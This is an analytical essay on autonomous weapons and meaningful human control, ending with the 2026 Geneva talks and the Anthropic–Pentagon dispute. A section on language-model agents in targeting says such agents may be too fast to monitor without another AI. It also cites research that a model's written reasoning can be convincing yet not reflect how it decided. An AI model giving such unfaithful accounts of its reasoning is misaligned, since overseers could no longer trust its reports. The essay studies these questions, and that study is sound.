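If the army uses soldiers, those 30 people can complain that they died so that a human could think about the attack first. If it uses the weapons, the 15 can complain that nobody considered whether to kill them. Both complaints deserve an answer, but twice as many people have the first. Before the strikes, no resident knows which group they will belong to. Each faces a 0.4% risk of death from the soldiers and a 0.25% risk from the weapons, so most would probably choose the weapons.

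Heyns's principle implies that the army should use soldiers whatever the numbers are. Germany's constitutional court took a comparably firm line on shooting down hijacked aircraft. Supporters of absolute principles often argue that killing people is worse than failing to save them, but that defence does not apply here because the army does the killing in either case. If the weapons would kill 39 people and soldiers would kill 40, the army might reasonably choose soldiers for the sake of dignity. That choice would be much harder to defend if the weapons would kill 25, and if they would kill 2, it would be very hard to explain to the families of the other 38.

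Supporters of human control have better replies that dispute the choice itself. An army could let the software find targets and have a person decide on each strike. If that led to 28 deaths, requiring a human decision would lead to three more deaths than leaving it to the machine, instead of 15 more. Heyns also points out that weapons which spare an army's own soldiers may make governments readier to fight, so that total deaths rise even if each conflict kills fewer people. In the example, the advantage disappears once the army carries out 160 strikes instead of 100, because 160 strikes at the lower rate also kill 40 civilians.

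Both replies, like the claim that machines would save lives, depend on facts about how armies behave. Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the US military brought AI into targeting, which is a reason not to assume that machines would lower the death toll. But anyone who relies on these replies is no longer arguing that the machine must not decide even if it judges well.

Hospitals can often avoid the dilemma. If software ranks kidney patients better than surgeons do, a surgeon usually has time to examine the ranking, adopt it and explain it to Boris. Boris then gets the more accurate decision and a person who takes responsibility for it.

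### What people in nine countries think

Heyns wrote that nobody can ignore the strength of people's intuitive reactions to these weapons. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, measured such reactions in a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The polling company Ipsos questioned members of its online panels between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region.

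Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and the amount of human involvement varied within each set. The fully autonomous lethal use was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. Respondents also rated how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The table gives the average ratings for that statement and three of the six uses.

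| Country | Analysing satellite images | Identifying targets for air strikes | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
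| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous lethal system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but only the British average fell below 4, the middle of the scale (Jungherr and colleagues at one point give the middle as 3.5). So respondents strongly agreed with a ban in general terms while mildly accepting a particular autonomous weapon. The wording may partly explain the difference, since the system was defensive and the question did not mention civilians. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition.

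Respondents who objected to lethal autonomy on principle rated the autonomous system lower. But how beneficial respondents thought AI was for society predicted their rating about four times as strongly. Principled objections were almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together.

The averages probably overstate approval somewhat, because they leave out people who gave no rating, and people with stronger principled objections were more likely to leave all six uses unrated. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six, compared with 6.6% in China. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of war.

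A government can use these results to estimate how much resistance to expect, and they show that Heyns's intuition is widespread. They cannot show that the intuition is correct, since a majority can be wrong about who may kill whom. They also do not show how many people hold the view that Heyns and Asaro defend, because someone may want human control either because machines make mistakes or because a machine should not decide on death at all. Researchers would have to separate these groups by asking whether people would still object if the machine killed 25 civilians and soldiers killed 40. Jungherr and colleagues did not vary the expected number of civilian deaths.

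## The view that control can be built into the whole system

Respondents in all nine countries agreed that machines should not decide on life and death "without human control", but they were not asked how much control would be enough. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against harmful weapons, had raised that question in 2013 by calling for "meaningful human control" over every attack. Philosophers and engineers have since turned the phrase into a theory. They treat control as a property of a machine together with its designers, users and the rules they work under, so a person need not approve each of the machine's actions.

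### The campaign for meaningful human control

In March 2013 a British minister told parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and that this would be legal provided the system had properly assessed necessity, distinction and proportionality. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out the conflict and asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, explain what that involved, and support a treaty against fully autonomous weapons.

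Article 36 listed three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have enough information about the area, the mission, the weapon's effects and the reason the system has proposed a particular target. A person must take a positive step to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. Article 36 did not consider it enough to set a mission's parameters, because somebody does that for any weapon.

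The group also objected to the ministry's remark that proportionality was difficult for a machine "to solve". It argued that nobody can say in general where civilian harm becomes excessive, so there is no solution for a machine to find. It added that the law draws its authority from people who could break it and choose not to, and that hardly anyone would want a weapon that was free to break the law. This is a claim about the nature of law, so improving the software would not resolve it.

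Human Rights Watch (2016) reported that the states meeting in Geneva were beginning to agree that meaningful human control should be central to their talks. By then Article 36 (2016) had reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, does not really have control.

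### Tracking and tracing

Those premises rule out two extremes but do not define control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for a definition in the philosophy of moral responsibility. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. Guidance control requires two things of the process that leads to the action.

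The process must be moderately responsive to reasons. If there were a strong reason to act differently, a person using the process would recognise that reason and act on it in a wide enough range of circumstances. A man with a severe fear of open spaces fails this condition if he sees that he ought to go out and help someone in the street but cannot do it. The process must also be the person's own, and it is not if someone has brainwashed them. People who settle a question by tossing a coin have made the coin part of their own process, so they cannot blame it for the result.

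Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act, much like the coin. They then turn Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

1. **Tracking.** The system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". It must also respond to the facts that bear on those reasons.
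2. **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

Tracking concerns what would happen if things were different, an idea Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system that tracks would register children at the target if any were there, and would not if there were none. If the commander's reasons changed, its behaviour would change too. A good record does not prove that a system meets these conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by checking for snow in the background. It did well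 until someone showed it a husky in the snow, which it labelled a wolf.

The button-presser can fail both conditions. Suppose the light comes on for a school bus as readily as for a tank, and she presses the button either way. The system fails tracking because her presence doesn't make it respond to the difference. She doesn't know what makes the light come on, so nobody can trace the attack to her understanding. They might still trace it to a commander or an engineer, but only if that person knows the system's limits and accepts responsibility for its effects.

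In principle, a system can meet the conditions for human control without a person approving each act. Asaro and others insist on a human decision shortly before every attack, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can control an outcome from a distance in space and time. They partly accept a proposal by the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who thinks a commander keeps control by following NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets and weapons. But they argue that following procedures doesn't guarantee understanding. A commander would have to judge, among other things, how the weapon copes with a particular battlefield, whether the enemy could tamper with it and whether staff could switch it off in time. They also thought that the robots of 2018 would fail the tracking condition if they started attacks unsupervised in unpredictable surroundings.

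Under this theory, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, because the weapon does what she wants and she can answer for it. The theory's authors accept this awkward consequence. Meaningful human control therefore makes it possible to attribute a crime to someone, but does not prevent it. Whether the conditions are met also depends heavily on whose reasons count as relevant, since the weapon does not respond at all to the reasons that matter to her victims.

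### Limits on target, place and time

Armies already control some weapons by restricting them beforehand. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) used the example of sensor-fused munitions, which search a small area for a signal such as the heat of a tank's engine and strike the first match. The commander chooses the area shortly before launch and makes no further decisions about the strike. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus may give off similar heat, so her control depends on knowing what else is in the area during the short time the weapon is active.

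The effect of such limits is easy to calculate for a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose the drone searches for the heat of large engines in a district where an average of one civilian vehicle with a matching heat pattern appears per 100 square kilometres each hour. The average number of these vehicles that appear during a mission is then 0.01 × area in square kilometres × hours.

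| Mission | Area | Duration | Matching civilian vehicles expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 km² | 30 minutes | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| Long | 100 km² | 8 hours | 8 | over 99.9% |

The munition and its software are the same in both rows. Limiting the number of attacks also matters. One munition explodes once and can hit at most one bus, whereas 20 on the long mission could hit all eight vehicles. Restricting the type of target may help most, because a munition that homes in on the signals of air-defence radars would not target a bus. In 2020 the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute jointly recommended limits on targets, area, duration and the number of attacks.

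Article 36 adds that the commander's own intentions may change after launch, which is another reason to keep missions short. However, the size of the area alone can be misleading, because a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a few streets.

Engineers need guidance for other systems as well. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four design properties in 2023 to connect tracking and tracing with engineering practice:

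- The designers state the conditions, including moral ones, under which the system may operate. They call this its "moral operational design domain".
- People and the system represent the task and its surroundings in compatible ways, so that each can work with what the other is doing.
- Nobody carries more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system justify.
- Explicit links connect the system's actions to those of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

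In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) illustrates the first property with a self-driving car. Its designers could forbid it to leave the road except in an emergency, and could also stop it from judging its passenger's choice of destination. The car would then not drive over a neighbour's flower bed but would still take a gambler to the casino. The third property protects operators. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster relief, Longo (2026) warns that blame otherwise tends to fall on whoever was nearest the machine.

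### A loitering munition and a kidney ranking

The loitering munition fails tracking on the long mission because it would attack a school bus that drove into the area, and no one would be watching. On the short mission the munition is no better at distinguishing targets, but the whole system may be. Suppose the commander picks a valley with no public road, a second drone watches the approaches, and an officer can call off the attack by radio. The officer would cancel if a bus appeared, and could also cancel if the enemy offered to surrender. Without the radio link, the only argument that the system satisfies tracking is that such events are unlikely in half an hour.

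The short mission could still fail the tracing condition. Suppose the programmers know the sensor confuses buses with tanks but assume commanders will allow for it. The commander accepts responsibility for the attack but believes the sensor can tell the two apart. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case like this, in which nobody intends any misuse but no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Training the commander better would close the gap, as would requiring the manufacturer to disclose the fault.

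The kidney formula from the earlier example can rank patients without anyone approving each result. With *w* set at 1.5, Boris comes first. If he had waited four years instead of six, Ana would come first, so the ranking responds to waiting time, a reason the hospital board chose. The formula ignores Ana's earlier donation, but if a doctor can stop the process and refer her case to the board, the hospital's system as a whole responds to that donation. If the hospital removes that power to save time, its system no longer responds to the donation, although the software has not changed.

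The prediction of survival needs a separate check. Suppose one clinic treats the sickest patients, and the model has learned to predict an early death for anyone who goes there. If Ana goes there for convenience, the model will underestimate her chances, much as the other program misclassified a husky as a wolf. Tracing requires someone, perhaps the head of the transplant service, who understands what the model predicts and how *w* affects the ranking, and who accepts that Ana may demand an explanation. A doctor who reads out a ranking from a supplier's secret formula cannot explain it to her.

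### The return of formalisation

Tracking seems to require codifying morality, which critics of codification said was impossible. A machine can respond to a moral reason only if it represents that reason or if people confine it to conditions in which the reason will not change. Kozlovski divides the machine's task into identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them and acting on the result. In the kidney case, the weighing again depends on *w*.

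Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to order reasons by how directly they influence a system's behaviour. Under their sample rule for a car, the system follows a driver's immediate wish only if it does not conflict with a longer-term reason. A driver, Lucy, asks to take the wheel, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstacle, the car takes back control, because safety is the longer-term reason. The rule works in this case because few people would put the pleasure of driving above avoiding a crash. It does not help with Ana and Boris, whose claims do not fall into such an order.

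Kozlovski sees a deeper problem, which is that the reasons may not settle the matter even for a thoughtful person. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they are not exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would decide the question, and for most people it would not.

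A single score cannot express this, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Suppose the hospital board considers any *w* from 0.8 to 1.5 defensible. Ana comes first at 0.8 and Boris at 1.5. Software with one fixed *w* would report a clear winner even though the board's reasons do not determine one. It could instead test the whole range and pass the case to a doctor whenever the order changes. Kozlovski considers this approach but warns that the software would be much less useful if such cases were common. The board could also commit to one value within the range, provided it admits that other values were equally open to it.

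Confining the machine avoids the need to represent every reason, but someone must then predict that the reasons will still hold when it acts. Schmitt's advance limits have this weakness, because a judgement the commander makes at dawn may no longer fit the circumstances by noon.

Defenders of the theory answer that the machine need not handle the reasons itself, because people and institutions can. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to come from designers, lawmakers or policymakers as well as operators. They also suggest changing the machine's surroundings instead of the machine. For example, a self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists could have a separate lane. In Longo's version for disaster relief, a drone swarm may search, map and detect hazards by itself, while people set its purpose and boundaries, decide whom to rescue first and what risks rescuers should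 take, and review what the swarm did.

This answer largely succeeds. Engineers have to formalise only the boundary, such as a set of coordinates, a time limit and a type of radar signal, all of which a machine can measure. They don't have to define "excessive". The formalisation that remains is simple, and a commander can make it deliberately cautious.

Building control into the whole system works best, though, in the settings where armies need it least. The British doctrine note described a degree of autonomous operation as "probably achievable now" against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered places. It predicted that this would be of little use to future unmanned aircraft, which would fly long missions over crowded cities and coasts. Boundaries are hard to draw there, because civilians and fighters move through the same streets and a commander's reasons may change several times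 in a day. A transplant service cannot confine its software to easy cases either, since any patient's case may raise a new consideration. It has to rely on doctors who can intervene, and this safeguard depends on their willingness to do so.

### The charge of vagueness

Critics also say that the phrase "meaningful human control" is too loose to apply. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, note that it still has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that it could refer to control over a weapon, over the weapon's critical functions or over individual attacks. An officer who can switch off a loitering munition has some control over the weapon, but may know nothing about its next attack.

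Article 36 replied in 2016 that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states spelled out what those words required. It had offered the phrase to begin that negotiation. The group also wanted such a standard because the law of war requires human judgement about each attack but does not say how large an attack may be. If an army could call a week-long search of a province one attack, a single judgement at the start would cover every strike in it.

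That is a good defence of "meaningful human control" as a subject for negotiation, but not yet as a rule. A commander needs to know whether eight hours is too long, and she cannot work that out from the phrase. Tracking and tracing narrow the question, since an investigator can ask what the system would have done if a bus had appeared and who knew the answer. But people still have to decide which reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. The wording that has gained support in Geneva, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", is no more exact.

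### AI agents that interpret orders

Software that takes orders in ordinary language poses a new challenge to the theory. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents built on language models that would combine drone footage, radar tracks, intercepted messages and patrol reports. A commander could say that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and ask which one. The agent would direct more sensors at the trucks, compare the evidence and give a probable answer. Davidovic says it is unclear how far such systems have progressed in practice. But the US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it.

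These agents might track reasons better than older machines do. If someone told such an agent that the enemy was negotiating a surrender, it might infer that a broken-down tank was no longer worth attacking, even without a rule about negotiations.

Davidovic argues that the same abilities take decisions away from people. The agent decides when it has enough evidence and when to consult a human. It divides an order into smaller goals and rearranges them as conditions change. Its memory of past missions may lead it to respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer. She proposes, as a modest minimum, that human judgement must be a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome. But the way an agent combines the data often explains why one truck becomes a target and another does not. She concludes that agents that do this work in lethal operations do not meet this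 minimum.

One objection to Davidovic's argument is that developers and testers exercise judgement before anyone uses the agent. She replies that the agent reinterprets so much along the way that neither their intentions nor the commander's would explain the result. Another objection is that people could monitor the agent. She answers that it would process too much data too quickly for that, so they would need another AI tool to monitor it, and that tool would also have to interpret.

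A general keeps control of an army even though staff officers interpret orders, choose which reports to trust and set priorities, so her argument cannot rest only on who does the interpreting. The important difference is that staff officers can explain what they did and answer for it. An agent can also produce an explanation, but Kozlovski cites research by Barez and colleagues which found that a language model's written reasoning can be convincing without reflecting how it reached its answer. The agent's changing memory also makes tracking harder to verify, because a test from last month may not describe how the agent behaves today.

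An army could bring such an agent closer to meeting the theory's conditions by restricting it. Ordinary software could enforce the required level of evidence, so that the model could not lower it, and operators could clear the agent's memory between missions. They could also forbid it from discarding a source without telling an analyst. Each restriction would make the agent easier to test and to answer for, but would remove some of the speed and flexibility that armies want from it. Davidovic thinks an outright ban on these agents in data fusion and battle management is unrealistic.

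## The view that existing law and commanders' judgement are enough, and the talks in Geneva

An army can choose to limit a weapon's targets, area and running time, but governments disagree over whether international law should require it to. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, agreed in 2013 to hold expert meetings on the subject. Governments have argued about it in Geneva under the CCW since then. The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Russia and the United States, the most prominent opponents of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, both say that existing law is enough.

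### The case against a new treaty

Russia said at a meeting in September 2026 that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it sees no convincing argument for further prohibitions, according to an unofficial automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia called human control important for complying with the law, but wants each state to choose the form that control takes. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm war causes.

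The law of war applies to people, not their equipment. A commander who attacks an ammunition depot must consider the family next door whether she fires a shell or releases an autonomous drone. If she sends a drone that cannot tell buses from tanks into a busy district, she already breaks the rule against indiscriminate attacks. On this view, a treaty would only repeat her existing duties. Supporters of new rules reply that the law leaves gaps in accountability because it places obligations on states and individuals rather than machines. The chairman of the talks made this point to Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint.

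Opponents of a treaty also argue that people can exercise judgement long before a weapon strikes. Israel said they can do so when designing the system, setting its operating limits, planning a mission and deciding to activate the weapon. In another exchange, recorded in a United Nations transcript, Israel said that once the people planning an attack have determined the specific target, a human has already made the critical judgement. This is convincing for a missile that an officer fires at a particular warship, because the missile only has to find the ship she chose. It is less convincing for a weapon that searches a valley for anything resembling a tank, because the officer has judged a class of objects and predicted what else will be in the valley.

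A fixed requirement for human control could also rule out useful weapons. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Suppose a ship's radar detects four missiles 18 kilometres away, each flying at 900 metres per second, so that they will arrive in 20 seconds. If an officer needs 8 seconds to check and approve each interception, she can approve only two before the missiles hit. Requiring her approval for every shot would lead to sailors' deaths and would rarely save a civilian.

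The United States made a broader version of this argument in 2018, in papers for the Geneva talks. It said automated target recognition and self-guiding munitions could help soldiers hit their intended targets, and that states should encourage such improvements instead of stigmatising them. India also warned against stigma in September 2026, and said states face different security conditions.

Whether more precise weapons spare civilians depends on how armies use them. The ICRC says in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* that the most technologically sophisticated conflicts of recent years have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" instead of better results for civilians. That is a fair reason to be wary of promises about precision, but the evidence does not separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of how many bombs an army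 drops and where, so a government could accept the ICRC's observation and still want the more precise weapon.

### Directive 3000.09

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes a domestic US framework of directives and a law-of-war manual that shapes how the Pentagon buys and uses autonomous weapons and trains people to operate them. The central document is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It is the source of the US requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

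The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In one of its 2018 papers, the United States explained that no single level of human judgement suits every situation. It also distinguished judgement from control, because an operator who presses a button by reflex may control the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. Article 36 also says that pressing a button is not enough, but it wants an international standard for what would be enough, while the United States wants commanders to decide case by case.

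The 2023 directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack do not need the senior officials' approval, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive it for other weapons when the military need is urgent.

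A weapon that honestly passed these checks would avoid many of the failures that critics fear. The loitering munition that searches 100 square kilometres for eight hours would have difficulty passing if the tests took account of civilian vehicles such as buses. But the Pentagon writes the rules, conducts the reviews and grants the waivers. The directive doesn't bind other countries' armies, and a later administration can rewrite it without asking Congress. Austria told the September meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law that all countries claim to apply.

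### What the ICRC would add

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly. For all others, it proposes restrictions on the type of target and on the area, duration, situation and scale of use.

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC explains why it would prohibit automated weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also notes that police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups might modify or misuse them. Its proposed clause would cover any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any weapon whose target profile represents a person.

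The ICRC also proposes limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles. Other objects become lawful targets through their use. A civilian bus carrying troops is a military objective, but it may be taking children to school by the time the weapon finds it. A tank remains a military objective, though its crew may surrender.

Under these rules the ship could still shoot down all four missiles without waiting for an officer, because a missile is military by nature. Singapore's example is therefore a sound objection to requiring constant control, but not to the ICRC's proposal. The ICRC told delegates that the law requires people to be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

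The two positions conflict over weapons that target people. Suppose two gunmen are firing from the roof of an apartment block. An army could destroy the roof with a bomb, or send a small autonomous drone that recognises people holding rifles. The ICRC's rule would forbid the drone and subject the bomb only to the ordinary proportionality test, even if the bomb would kill more residents. This is a strong point for opponents of a treaty, but the army could usually get the same precision from a drone with a remote operator, who might also notice a gunman throwing down his rifle. The prohibition would lead to more residents' deaths mainly where the enemy has jammed the operator's radio link and the army would bomb the roof rather than wait.

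### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

The Geneva talks have produced little law, but they have changed the words that states use for the human role. In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which the United States helped to draft. Under these principles, people must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and human-machine interaction can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. The principles did not adopt the phrase "meaningful human control", so states that favour early judgement could accept them as easily as states that want a person present at the end.

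In 2024 the chairman, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a draft, known as the rolling text, that he revised after each round of talks. By 2025 it contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* shows that he asked states what they would be accepting with this phrase, including whether it acknowledged that people may sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. "Context-appropriate", like "appropriate" in US policy, lets the amount of human involvement vary, but the rolling text went further than the US phrase by keeping the word "control".

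At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chairman proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records why delegates cared about the order. Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could easily be read as a demand for continuing human control while the weapon operates. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only part of how armies control weapons, and that the judgement the law requires must stay human. A software limit that keeps a drone inside a valley, for example, could then count as control. Portugal had objected that control must be inherently human. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but would accept the new one. Greece's reason was that the draft made clear that humans exercise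 the control.

The delegates also disagreed over whether the measures listed in the draft were duties. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could turn safeguards into options. The ICRC read "can limit" more strictly, to mean that users must always be able to limit the weapon, even if they do not always do so. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. A commander whose drone has no working recall signal would not meet the requirements under the ICRC's reading, but might under Canada's.

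Singapore objected to another proposal, under which people would keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", because it thought this contradicted the idea of autonomy. The proposal would indeed have excluded weapons that nobody can recall. These are the weapons most exposed to a change of circumstances after launch, such as when the enemy has begun to surrender but the tank keeps its value in the software.

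### The text of 4 September 2026

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) dates the adoption of the group's report to 4 September, although the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day. The chairman had suggested that delegates "stop the clock" while they finished. The text is a non-binding set of "elements of an instrument", which states could later turn into a treaty or something weaker.

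One element describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is. The December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), covered combinations of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". According to a United Nations transcript, the chairman put on record shortly before the adoption that states should read "is capable of" as the operative words in the final version. A weapon therefore belongs in the category because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended.

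The description also depends on how much the planners have decided. If they have identified a particular formation, such as five tanks an officer has seen at a bridge, they have chosen what the text calls a "specific group of targets", and the weapon falls outside the category. If they have named only a class, such as any tank in the valley, and the system picks which ones to attack, the weapon stays in the category. This distinction is close to the one between judging a particular case and writing a rule for future cases.

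The part on the human role requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that people use these weapons lawfully. The United States praised this part as a critical advance. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington had sought flexibility over how people exercise judgement, and that opposition from states including the United States and Russia kept the talks going late into the night.

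According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version of the text covers only the law of war, where earlier versions covered all international law, and no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. A few weeks earlier, the ICRC had called the requirements of predictability and reliability essential. It had also asked states to include its own proposals on weapons that target people and on objects that are military by nature, which were missing from the July draft.

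Dropping reliability from the agreed elements could matter in practice. The chairman said that the remaining safety measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects. A commander may understand that her munition mistakes one bus in ten for a tank. The general law would still limit where she could use it, but the elements would no longer call for its makers to build a better sensor.

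Some governments that joined the consensus think they conceded little. Türkiye, for example, joined on the conditions that the references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control. It takes the word "must", wherever it appears in the text, to describe duties that a state already has. Austria, by contrast, was disappointed with the result and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to use the result as the basis for a treaty.

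### Two more years to "develop" an instrument

By September, 76 states had called for negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and decides by majority vote, approved a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument. Anews reports that 163 states supported that call. Such a resolution puts political pressure on governments but does not bind them, and it cannot override the consensus rule in Geneva.

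The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, a meeting at which members decide on future work, ended early on 21 November 2026. According to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited by Yeni Şafak, a majority wanted a legally binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the expert group's mandate, so the conference gave the group two years to "develop" an instrument and to recommend what legal force it should have. A binding protocol is one of the options.

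The verb matters because a mandate to negotiate would have committed states to bargaining over a treaty text. Under the mandate they accepted, they can work for two years on detailed rules and then publish them as guidance. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

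Both reactions are reasonable. The president of the conference, Julien Thöni, expects the work to clarify which weapons the law of war allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate, which is the structure the ICRC wanted. But a government that opposes binding rules gave up very little, since it can block them again after the two years end.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States and China resist a fixed rule for autonomous weapons but have accepted one for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", without qualifying "human control" as "appropriate" or "context-appropriate".

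This promise was easier to make because a country faces such a decision at most a few times in its history. A mistaken launch could kill millions, so the case for accepting some delay is much stronger than on a ship under missile attack. The statement is a political declaration with no means of verification, and it covers the decision itself but not the software that might warn a president of incoming missiles. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false warning is formally in control but may have very little information to judge by. US policy since 2022 goes further than the statement, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

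The Lima statement weakens the general claim that any fixed requirement for human control is unworkable, but it does not show where else such a requirement would be worth its drawbacks. Supporters of the ICRC's proposal can argue that attacks on people also justify one, because the law protects soldiers who surrender and a machine may fail to recognise a surrender. Opponents can reply that a rule for one very rare decision offers little guidance for thousands of quick ones.

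### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic raised the same questions in the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's AI models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough and the company would not knowingly put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said Anthropic had offered to help improve reliability.

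The Pentagon replied that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but it objected to a company dictating terms for military decisions. This is the same argument made against a treaty, that the law already sets the limits and commanders decide within them. The argument has a good democratic reason behind it, because voters can remove a government but not the management of an AI company. Yet Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so "all lawful purposes" would have included the use that the Pentagon said it did not want. Anthropic was asking the Pentagon to give its assurance in a form that officials could not withdraw.

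When the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might endanger military systems, and Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another statute while it considered the case. Both rulings were provisional and concerned the government's treatment of the company, not how much human judgement the use of an autonomous weapon requires.

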